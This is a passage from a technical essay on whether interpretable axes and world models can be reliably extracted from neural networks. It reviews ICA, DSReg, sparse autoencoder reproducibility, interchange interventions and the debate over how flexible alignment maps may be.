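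Finding preferred axes would also greatly reduce the outside information needed. If we knew every latent variable's value for a single photograph, and these values were nonzero and all different in magnitude, only one ordering and one set of signs would fit. Determining an arbitrary rotation in 768 dimensions takes hundreds of such photographs.

### Individual neurons

The neurons are the obvious candidates for preferred axes. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the surrounding weights generally can't undo a rotation of its inputs. But every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running total, called the *residual stream*, through matrices that can absorb a rotation. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) describes this freedom to rotate as a joint rotation of the weights in adjacent blocks.

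Training might still favour some axes. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, scales each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradient, so its path depends on the coordinate system. Suppose the loss falls fastest in the direction (3, 1). Adam's first step changes both parameters by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). If we turn the coordinate system by 45 degrees, Adam's first step goes in the direction (1, 0) of the original coordinates instead. Plain gradient descent would move in the direction (3, 1) in both coordinate systems.

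*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that some random rotations of the parameter space make Adam perform worse, and that its performance drops further as the rotation mixes more of the network. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* adds that, in three small networks, the main directions of curvature in the loss were more closely aligned with individual parameters than random directions would be. A few bias parameters accounted for much of this alignment. Both results concern axes in weight space, so they suggest why neurons might be preferred axes but don't show that they are.

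*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) directly measures how activations are distributed over different directions. In its test, the activation function singled out axes other than the neurons' own. After training, the activations clustered around the activation function's axes and showed almost no preference for the neurons'. A neuron therefore has special status only if some operation treats it separately, not just because it is a column in the matrix.

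De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far on language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They gave 627 sentences to Pythia-160M, a second copy trained from another seed, and 11 other models. They matched each neuron in one model with the most strongly correlated neuron in the other, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. They then rotated one model's activations at random and repeated the procedure. For lamp networks A and C, this kind of matching gives an average correlation of 1, and rotating A by 45 degrees lowers it to 0.67.

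In the language models, the average correlation fell from 0.27 with the original neurons to 0.25 after a full random rotation. This small drop appeared in all 12 pairs. Even the two copies of Pythia-160M reached only 0.30. The best-matching rotation the researchers found did far better than the original neurons, so they call the axes "partially canonical".

Rotation thus lowered the score by only about 8%, so most of the neuron-to-neuron agreement doesn't depend on using the neuron axes. With hundreds of axes to choose from, almost any set will contain some that resemble a given target. Neuron axes match slightly better than random ones, but not nearly well enough to serve as a shared coordinate system.

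De Varda and colleagues also distinguish axes that recur across systems from axes that match an interpretable property, since an axis can do one without the other. They found that the original neurons did slightly better than rotated axes on both measures. Rotation lowered the match with individual points in human brain scans from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. It also lowered the match with features of grammar and word meaning.

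Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, found even less agreement in the middle layers of small language models that differed only in their random seed. After two of the models were aligned by their output vectors, the directions that represented the same concept in each were about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated directions would be. A map that aligns two networks at the output therefore does not necessarily align their middle layers, although some other rotation might.

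Oskin's networks didn't seem to need any particular orientation. Twenty-five runs with 13 fixed rotations inserted halfway through the network all reached the same quality. Oskin also drew a random set of axes before training and penalised correlations between the networks' coordinates along them. The networks adopted these axes without performing any worse.

Someone who controls training could thus give every network the same set of axes. But uncorrelated coordinates stay uncorrelated when reordered, so this penalty doesn't determine which concept goes on which axis. It also doesn't help with networks that others have already trained.

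### Independent components

Instead of relying on the neurons, we can look for special directions in the distribution of activations. Independent component analysis does this in two steps. The first is whitening, which reduces any linear ambiguity to a rotation. Suppose two centred representations satisfy X = X′M for some invertible matrix M. After whitening, both have the identity matrix I as their covariance, and some matrix U still relates them:

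X̂ = X̂′U

The covariance of X̂ is therefore UᵀIU = UᵀU. Since this must equal I, U is orthogonal.

The second step uses the fact that a mixture of independent variables is generally closer to Gaussian than its ingredients. Suppose the lamp is equally likely to stand anywhere in a square room whose walls run east–west and north–south. One measure of distance from a Gaussian is *excess kurtosis*, which for a variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of its fourth power minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for an evenly spread variable. If we turn the axes by an angle θ, each new coordinate has an excess kurtosis of

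−1.2 (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

The excess kurtosis is −1.2 when the axes run parallel to the walls and −0.6 when they are at 45 degrees. Searching for the least Gaussian directions therefore finds the axes parallel to the walls, with only their order and which way each one points left undetermined.

Nelson and colleagues prove that this procedure tolerates small errors. If the representations from two training runs agree to within ε after the best invertible linear map, then their ICA coordinates agree to within

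Kε + K′ε²

after the best signed permutation. The constants grow if the representation barely varies in some direction, or if the ICA criterion has only a shallow optimum. The theorem doesn't require the components to be independent. It requires only that the criterion has a clear optimum that is unique up to order and sign, so ICA can return the same axes on every run even if nothing in the world varies independently along them.

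They added ICA to their comparison of pretrained networks, finding each network's axes separately and then matching them one to one across networks. The errors are again given as fractions of the representation's diameter.

| Pair | Reordered neurons | Best rigid fit | Best linear fit | ICA | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, two runs | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 25% |
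| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 | 38% |
| ResNet-18 image classifiers, two runs | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 | 40% |

The last column gives ICA's improvement over reordering the neurons, as a share of the improvement from the best rigid fit. The rigid fit uses paired inputs to choose the rotation, while ICA uses them only to match the axes after finding them, so 59% is impressive. But for the language model, ICA lowered the error only from 21.9% to 20.2% of the diameter, so the ICA axes were barely more reproducible than the neurons. All the errors were measured on the networks' training data.

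A second experiment tested whether the axes are useful. Nelson and colleagues used the representation of a masked autoencoder, trained on microscope images of cells, to predict whether a given gene was disabled. Their classifier consisted of decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time and so do better when the relevant information lies along single axes. They tested it on batches of images not used in training.

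For all six genes, whitening followed by ICA gave better predictions than whitening followed by a random rotation. The area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) was 0.02 to 0.04 higher. The two representations contain the same information, so the gain must come from the choice of axes.

### When the latents are Gaussian

ICA cannot separate Gaussian latents, but the LeJEPA recovery theorem requires the latents to be Gaussian. LeJEPA also trains its representation to be an isotropic Gaussian, so the better the training works, the less non-Gaussian structure remains for ICA to use.

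Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, point out that no other test of the distribution could do better, because rotating the representation leaves its distribution unchanged. Their method instead uses how the observations depend on the latents. Each latent affects a set of observed variables, which they call its *footprint*.

Suppose a photograph has four pixels. The brightness of a lamp affects only the first two, and the position of a window blind affects only the last two. A table with a row for each pixel and a column for each latent then has four nonzero entries. If we replace the latents with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, both new variables affect all four pixels and the table has eight nonzero entries. The distribution of the latents is the same as before, but the dependencies are less sparse. DSReg looks for the rotation that makes them sparsest:

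1. Train the network with LeJEPA, then whiten its representation and freeze it.
2. Choose a sample of points in the representation. Around each one, use the nearest neighbours to fit a linear map from the representation to the pixels.
3. Find the rotation that minimises the sum of the absolute values of the entries in these maps, averaged over the points.

The theorem concerns an idealised version that counts nonzero entries. If the representation is already a rotation of the true latents and two further conditions hold, the sparsest version recovers each latent up to order and sign.

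- *Structural diversity*: no two latents have the same footprint. Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another, as when a ceiling light affects the whole picture and a lamp only part of it.
- *No cancellation*: for each pixel, the effects of the different latents must not cancel in any fixed combination. In a purely linear camera, this fails as soon as one pixel depends on two latents, because their effects are then always in the same proportion.

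In simulations, DSReg recovered the latents almost perfectly whenever their footprints differed, even by a single observed variable. FastICA, a standard ICA algorithm, failed on the same representations. When two latents had identical footprints, DSReg recovered the plane that contained them but not the individual axes, as the theory predicts. On some image encoders trained from pixels, DSReg did as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels.

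Identical footprints seem common in raw pixels, although Zheng and colleagues call structural diversity a mild requirement and suggest that identical footprints might not occur in the real world. If a lamp can stand anywhere in an overhead photograph, moving it east or north can change any pixel, so its two coordinates have the same footprint. The researchers motivate their method with a robot that must move a cup without disturbing a knife, but the cup and the knife also have the same footprint if each can lie anywhere on the table.

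The practical version may do better than the theorem, because it examines dependencies one point at a time, and the cup and the knife rarely cover the same pixels at once. It still wouldn't separate the two coordinates of a single round lamp, because moving the lamp in any direction changes the picture equally around its edge. We could first add up the pixels in each row and each column, so that each coordinate would affect different sums. But this would mean choosing the east–west and north–south axes ourselves.

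Zheng and colleagues have tested DSReg only on simulated and rendered data. The method relies on derivatives of the observations, so it doesn't apply directly to text.

### Sparse dictionaries

A rotation of a d-dimensional layer can supply only d axes, and a network may represent many more than d concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) allows for this by learning a dictionary of F directions, with F usually much larger than d. It approximates each activation vector h as a weighted sum of a few of them:

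h ≈ Dz

The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, or *features*, and z is the *code*, a list of F weights, at most m of them nonzero. Researchers then try to interpret each feature, for example as a response to legal citations or adverbs of frequency.

If this equation were exact and its solution unique, it would solve the problem of coordinates. Suppose a second network's activations are h′ = Th for some invertible matrix T. Then

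h′ = TDz = (TD)z

The second network has a different dictionary, TD, but the same code. Two networks related by any invertible linear map would therefore have the same active features for every input, apart from the order and scale of the features.

Uniqueness depends on the dictionary's *spark*, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. The condition is

spark(D) > 2m

If two codes z and z′ gave the same activation, then D(z − z′) = 0. At most 2m entries of z − z′ are nonzero, so a nonzero difference would give a linear dependence among 2m or fewer columns of D, which the condition forbids. For example, three directions in a plane, no two of them parallel, have a spark of 3, so they give unique codes when only one direction is active at a time, but not when two are.

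The condition makes the codes unique for a given dictionary. The dictionary itself is unique only if the data also contain enough different combinations of features. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* that computing the spark is NP-hard. Practitioners instead use stricter conditions that are easier to check, such as requiring the columns to be nearly perpendicular.

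In practice, dictionaries vary considerably from run to run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both for the directions that detect the features and for the directions that reconstruct them. For an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. For a smaller SAE on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and about 35% still appeared in only one run when nine seeds were compared.

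Many of the features without a partner had explanations that predicted well when they would be active, so not all of them were noise. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries decreased it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the variation to the many local optima of the training objective. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, not the unique list of features that the network uses.

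In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined which features fail to recur. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated how often each feature had a close match in another run. In their main setting, 52% of features were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they recurred in at most 5%. Their matching rule was looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only the reconstruction directions and let several features share a match.

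The unstable features mattered less to the network. They were active less than half as often as stable ones, and removing them harmed reconstruction and prediction much less, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate. Automatically generated explanations mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features but only 11% of stable ones.

However, the subspace spanned by the unstable features in one run also fitted those of other runs well, so their directions were not arbitrary. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs find the same region of activation space but divide it up differently. They reproduced this in a simulation with 80 features in general position and 20 features confined to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 features in almost every run, but each of the other 20 only about a quarter of the time. We would expect this from the spark condition,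 because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

If this explanation is right, the unstable features have the same rotational ambiguity as before, but within a smaller space. That space isn't very small in GPT-2, where the roughly 1,600 unstable features span about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions by one measure of effective size. Even unrelated subspaces that large would overlap considerably. The researchers also caution that the simulation shows the mechanism can produce unstable features, but doesn't prove that it produces all of them.

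More training didn't eliminate the instability. The unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE made more difference than longer training did.

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
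| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest weights for each token, while JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature. At 90.2% of variance explained, JumpReLU has about a third as many unstable features as TopK, so much of the instability comes from the method rather than the network.

### Making dictionaries reproducible

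One response is to change the SAE so that its solution is closer to unique. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders sharing the same dictionary can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features for the same input. They also prove that both the dictionary and the codes are nearly unique, up to a signed permutation, if the reconstruction error is small, the data contain varied enough combinations of features, and the directions active in any two inputs are nearly perpendicular.

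They tried three changes to a TopK SAE, adding each to the previous ones. The first allows negative weights, the second pushes directions towards being perpendicular if they are likely to compete, and the third replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines its code over several steps. The table gives two measures of agreement between seeds. Overlap is the number of features active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either.

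| Version | Overlap, simulated data | Dictionary similarity, Pythia-160M | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Overlap, DINOv2 (vision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Negative weights allowed | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Near-perpendicular directions | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Several encoding steps | 0.997 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

With 40 active features per token, an overlap of 0.40 means that about 23 of them match, and 0.63 means about 31. On simulated data with a true sparse dictionary, the full method was almost perfectly reproducible. On real activations, it was the least reproducible of the four, although it had the lowest reconstruction error. The researchers attribute this to optimisation. Alternatively, real activations may not be exact sparse sums, in which case there may be no single correct dictionary.

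Wang and colleagues try to remove the remaining permutation as well. They train the SAE to reconstruct activations from only its first feature, its first two and so on, which encourages it to put the most useful features first. In an idealised setting that meets the spark condition, they prove that this recovers the true features in order of how often they occur. On the language model Gemma-2 2B, the order was more consistent across seeds than with earlier methods. The earliest features also matched better, but the average match over all 4,096 features was worse.

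Another option is to keep only the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the dictionaries from several runs, removed duplicates and built a new SAE from the most reproducible features. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that the instability has been overstated. They assume that every activation is exactly a sparse sum of at most K "atomic" features and the data contain rich enough combinations of them. They prove that no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity can reproduce the activations, under a condition similar to the spark condition. A dictionary with fewer features would need at least 2K active features for some inputs.

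They also prove that, under further conditions, an SAE too small to hold all the atoms recovers the most common ones. Features of a small SAE should then reappear in larger ones. In two text embedding models, about 70% of the features in 4,000-feature SAEs had matches in all five larger sizes they trained, up to 131,000 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, while the overlap between principal components was usually zero and at most 15%.

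These results are compatible with the earlier ones if common features are reproducible and rare ones are not. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the most frequently active features tended to recur in every run, while the rarest tended not to recur in any. A small SAE would then consist mostly of reproducible features, and enlarging it would add more rare ones.

All these comparisons retrain the SAE on activations from a single network, so they test whether the method is stable. The argument that linearly related networks have the same codes is about separately trained networks, which are a harder test. The SAE can learn different codes for two networks even if they are linearly related, because it minimises squared error, and stretching the activations changes which errors add most to the loss.

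### Stable axes and true variables

If a method returned the same axes for every network, the axes would be statistically identifiable up to a signed permutation, but calling them the world's own variables would require more assumptions. Nelson and colleagues prove that ICA recovers the true latents, to within a small error, if those latents are independent and non-Gaussian, the camera nearly preserves distances between them, and an autoencoder reconstructs every image perfectly. ICA can return the same axes for different networks without any of these assumptions about the world.

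When those assumptions roughly hold, ICA can work well. Researchers tested it on four sets of images of simulated scenes and a real robot. Applying ICA to an ordinary autoencoder raised the average score for how purely each coordinate tracks one true factor from 0.39 to 0.65. The best of three methods designed to separate the factors scored 0.59. However, the researchers used the known factors to choose among training runs, which isn't possible when the factors are unknown.

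When the assumptions fail, the axes may still be real features of the world, but not the ones an investigator expects. If the walls of the square room run northeast and northwest, ICA will find the directions of the walls in every network. An investigator who assumes the first axis is east because it recurs in every network will be wrong by 45 degrees. In a world where lamps usually stand next to chairs, a sparse dictionary might contain a single direction for "lamp with chair" in every run, because one direction describes most photographs more briefly than two.

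A plausible explanation also doesn't settle what an axis represents. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Few of the features recurred across seeds, but automatic explanations of the features could still score highly. Recurrence is therefore the better test of whether a feature reflects something in the trained network. Testing whether it corresponds to a variable in the world requires checking it against the world, for example by moving the lamp and seeing which feature changes.

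## Can a flexible readout find a world model that is not there?

An investigator who can't find a network's preferred axes could use a flexible readout to search for them, but the more flexible the readout is, the less its success shows about the network. Suppose a layer with random weights maps every photograph of the room to a different point. A flexible enough readout can recover the lamp's position from that layer, because it could also recover the position from the photograph itself.

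Researchers therefore often follow a successful readout with a second test, in which they change the activations that supposedly encode a variable and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. This test is harder to pass by accident, but almost any hypothesis can still pass it if the readout is flexible enough.

### Swapping activations

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes causes and effects inside a more complicated system. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then compares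 the two results.

Their example network receives the objects as numbers x₁ to x₄. Its first hidden layer has four neurons, with the values max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃). The first two neurons are both zero exactly when the first pair matches, so they seem to encode B₁. An *interchange intervention* tests this:

1. Run the network on a base input, (0, 0, 1, 0). The first pair matches and the second differs, so the answer is no. The hidden layer is (0, 0, 1, 0).
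2. Run it on a source input, (1, 0, 0, 0), whose first pair differs. The hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0).
3. Return to the base run, replace the first two neurons' values with those from the source run, and let the later layers finish from (1, 0, 1, 0).
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. Both pairs now count as differing, so the answer should be yes.

The network also outputs yes. If we had guessed that the first and third neurons encode B₁, the swap would have produced (1, 0, 0, 0) and the output no, which does not match the algorithm's output.

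*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that this average doesn't show which inputs the algorithm describes correctly. For example, an IIA of 64% could mean that swaps always work when both inputs come from one group containing 80% of the inputs, and always fail otherwise.

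Trained networks rarely represent each variable in its own neurons. Researchers therefore apply a reversible *alignment map* φ to the layer, swap some of the new coordinates, and convert back with φ⁻¹. *Distributed alignment search* trains φ to raise the IIA while the network stays frozen. The usual version, described in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), restricts φ to orthogonal maps, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

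### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes empty if φ can be any reversible map. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer sends two inputs to the same activations.
- From every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
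- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Every algorithm that solves the same task then has an alignment map with perfect IIA. For an algorithm with a single internal variable v, the proof works roughly as follows.

1. Only countably many activations ever occur, but a single coordinate has uncountably many possible values. So φ can give each activation its own value on every coordinate. The first coordinate alone then identifies the input, and therefore determines v.
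2. A swap combines the source's first coordinate with the base's other coordinates. The combination identifies both inputs, so it determines what the algorithm would answer after the swap.
3. If this combination never occurs in an ordinary run, φ⁻¹ can send it anywhere. We choose activations from which the later layers produce the algorithm's answer. Such activations fill a continuous region, so an unused one is always available.

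The alignment map is in effect a lookup table of correct answers. The network only has to keep inputs apart and be able to produce every output. The theorem covers only algorithms that give the right answers, so it doesn't show that a lamp detector can be aligned with a chess program. But it does mean that a successful alignment is no evidence of how the network reaches its answers, which is what someone looking for a world model wants to know.

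The proof doesn't show that anyone could find such maps, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn them with reversible neural networks. They first trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons on the two-pairs task, using vectors of four numbers as the objects. With orthogonal maps, the natural algorithm's IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the network had already used B₁ and B₂ by then. With flexible maps, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer. Even when the network had random weights, flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

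The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The flexible map fitted 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy but never exceeded 55% on 1.28 million, so it probably lacked the capacity. Geiger and colleagues take the difficulty of learning these maps as a sign of how contrived they are. That reasoning fits this algorithm, but the natural algorithm was easy to align.

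The second task was *indirect object identification*. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a language model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names recur in their original order or in reverse. Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia, from 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the task. Flexible maps achieved near-perfect IIA in all four sizes when the models' weights were random. Orthogonal maps came close to perfect IIA only after training, and their IIA roughly tracked the model's performance on the task.

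A simple check would identify the random networks. If we replace an input's coordinates with the same values, φ and φ⁻¹ cancel and the network gives its usual wrong answers. But this check can't detect when a network solves the task by a different algorithm from the one proposed.

Sutter and colleagues created that situation with a third task, training networks to use one of two logically equivalent algorithms and then testing for both. At the trained layer, orthogonal maps gave about 100% for the right algorithm and 75% or 65% for the wrong one, while flexible maps almost eliminated the difference. The comparison favours orthogonal maps because the training had placed each variable in designated neurons, but the flexible maps still failed to identify the algorithm the networks had been trained to use.

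### Many explanations of one small network

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Each had two inputs and two small hidden layers, and learned logic gates such as XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. A network could compute XOR as "either but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers counted 56 such formulas of limited depth.

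They searched in two ways. In the first, they looked for a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's outputs by itself, and then labeled its neurons with logic gates that fit their activations. In the second, they started from an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that pass every interchange intervention.

| | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| One XOR network, three neurons per hidden layer | 85 perfect circuits, with 535.8 interpretations each on average | 159 perfect mappings for two algorithms |
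| Median explanations, two neurons per hidden layer | 38 | 8 |
| Median explanations, five neurons per hidden layer | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The results were therefore non-unique in four ways. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour, one circuit had several interpretations, several algorithms fitted one network, and one algorithm fitted in several places in the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Many of the counts are lower bounds because the search excluded the larger circuits.

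Rival explanations are unusually easy to find in these networks because two binary inputs give only four cases to get right, apart from some added noise. Training a network on more gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This fits Huh and colleagues' argument that each extra task rules out some representations. However, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

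Some of the four kinds of non-uniqueness are more serious for extraction than others. If a network stores the lamp's position in two places, reading it from either place is correct. It is a bigger problem if two different algorithms both fit the network, because they may make different predictions once someone modifies the network or gives it a new kind of input.

### When a translation counts as an implementation

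The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem earlier. They argued that if the rules for matching physical states to computational ones are loose enough, almost any object implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues regard Sutter's theorem as a stronger version of this argument, but still defend causal abstraction.

They define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations, and illustrate the difficulty with a second circuit for the two-pairs task. This circuit computes D₁, whether the first pair matches, and D₂, the final answer, directly from the inputs. It has no separate variable for whether the second pair matches, but we can deduce this because the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. A translation therefore turns this circuit into the natural algorithm. However, changing B₁ alone requires altering how the circuit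 computes D₂.

Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements the natural algorithm in a minimal sense, since we can, at least in principle, use the translation to control the circuit, but they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. We usually want to predict what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried or after further training, and a contrived translation is unlikely to help.

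This division seems reasonable, but it leaves the problem of choosing the right restrictions. Someone extracting a world model needs the explanatory kind of translation, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to vary between systems and tasks.

### Are the restrictions justified?

The most common restriction is to linear maps, and part of its justification does not depend on the results it gives. Later layers take weighted sums of earlier layers' outputs, and if two models make equal predictions, their last hidden layers can differ only by an invertible linear map. But this supports all invertible linear maps, not just rotations, and is little guide to earlier layers. As counterexamples, Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length, although they knew of no causal variable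 that a pretrained large language model encodes nonlinearly.

Linear maps can also produce spurious findings. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps link causally unrelated features, which together imitate the proposed variable. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations failed on tasks that needed more expressive maps, but adding a general linear map to the rotation made spurious findings more likely.

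Another reply is to penalise complicated maps. Complexity carries some information, since simpler maps sufficed for indirect object identification as Pythia's training progressed. Geiger and colleagues also argue that learning systems tend towards compact solutions. But neither point determines how large the penalty should be, and Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation even in their tiny networks. A less arbitrary approach would be to test the readout on networks known to lack the variable, such as untrained ones, and reject any class of maps that succeeds there. This test would reject flexible maps on both of Sutter's main tasks.

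Requiring generalisation has the best independent justification, because a world model is partly for predicting new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names the maps had not been trained on, flexible maps no longer worked on a randomly initialised Pythia but still worked perfectly on the trained one. Orthogonal maps also did reasonably well on the trained model.

However, testing on new data alone isn't enough. In the two-pairs task, the test vectors were also new, and flexible maps still exceeded 80% on random networks, probably because the map had learned to compare vectors itself. Success on new inputs may therefore come from the map generalising rather than the network.

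A better test is to predict the network's ordinary behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, including its mistakes, because the map does not affect an ordinary run. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables located with linear maps help predict whether a language model will handle variants of a task correctly, such as a price comparison in another currency.

Finally, researchers can require several criteria at once. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends giving each variable a separate group of components, checking that the explanation doesn't ignore real influences, and changing several variables together. These requirements follow from what it means for an algorithm to describe a mechanism, but the paper concludes that they reduce the problem of contrived maps without eliminating it. If all the checks rely on the same alignment map, they also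 don't confirm that map independently.

### Comparing interpretations without stating them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare interpretations without proposing an algorithm. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the behaviour in question. They then test whether a network's representation is closer to its own variant's than to the other network's, measuring closeness by how well linear maps in both directions predict one representation from the other. The score is 0 if the network's own variant is always closer, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, since the two sets of implementations are then indistinguishable.

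They tested the method on 600 small Transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They had built these networks from six known procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting. Networks with the same procedure scored high. Networks with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with each other but 0.01 with the counting networks. For indirect object identification, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the two families use different circuits.

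The method could save work, since an interpretation of a small Pythia model might also apply to a larger one. But in this test it relied on circuits that other researchers had already found, and it shows only that two networks share an interpretation, not what that interpretation is. The class of alignment maps also matters in the theory. Sun and Toneva bound the difference between two interpretations by the difference between the networks' representations plus a term for how much each interpretation's implementations vary. If alignment maps are unrestricted, that term reaches its maximum and the bound is uninformative. They chose linear similarity partly because it is easy to compute.

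### How large should the class be?

If the class of readouts is too small, it misses real agreement. Suppose one network represents the lamp's position as (e, n), its distances east and north of the centre in metres, and another represents it as (e + n, n). The two networks can make identical predictions, because the next layer can undo the difference. To move the lamp one metre east in the first network, we can replace the first coordinate with its value from a photograph where the lamp is at (1, 1).

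In the second network, the same photograph has activations (2, 1). Copying its first coordinate into a run with the lamp at the centre gives (2, 0), which places the lamp two metres east. No rotation fixes this, because the directions for "east" and "north" are 45 degrees apart and rotated axes stay perpendicular. An investigator limited to rotations would find separate variables for east and north in the first network but not the second. An investigator who could use a linear map that subtracts the second coordinate from the first would find them in both.

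The right class of readout also depends on how we describe the world. Geiger and colleagues mention a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello, which at first seemed to encode the board nonlinearly. Neel Nanda and others showed in 2023 that a linear readout works well if it labels each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. If we write each of these properties as 1 or −1, a disc's colour is its ownership multiplied by the colour of the player to move. A linear readout is a weighted sum, which can't compute that product, so a linear readout for colour would have missed the network's model of the board.

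These examples suggest a minimum size for the class. Suppose a reversible map T turns one network's activations into another's, and φ locates a variable in the first network. Then φ ∘ T⁻¹, which undoes T and then applies φ, locates it in the second. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states the general rule that an abstraction carries over under a reversible change of variables. A fair comparison therefore needs a class that includes φ ∘ T⁻¹ whenever it includes φ, for every T by which equivalent networks can differ.

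At the last hidden layer, this means allowing all invertible linear maps, provided the answers are varied enough. At earlier layers, equal predictions alone leave any invertible map possible, and with a class that large, one can find any algorithm in any network that meets Sutter's assumptions. So predictions can't justify a readout class for hidden layers that is both large enough to be fair and small enough to be informative. The justification has to come from evidence about how trained networks differ, such as evidence that their hidden layers are close to linearly related.

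## What can be extracted without choosing coordinates?

An investigator who can't determine a network's coordinates can still extract any quantity that is the same in every coordinate system that remains possible. For example, if only a rotation is in doubt, the distance between the representations of two inputs is the same in all of them. Fewer quantities stay the same when a broader class of transformations is possible.

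### What each class preserves

Besides linear decodability, invertible linear maps preserve the number of dimensions a representation uses (its rank), parallelism and part of the dynamics. Suppose the state of the world follows the linear rule xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ plus noise, and a network represents it as y = Gx for some invertible matrix G. In the network's coordinates the rule is

yₜ₊₁ = GAG⁻¹yₜ + noise

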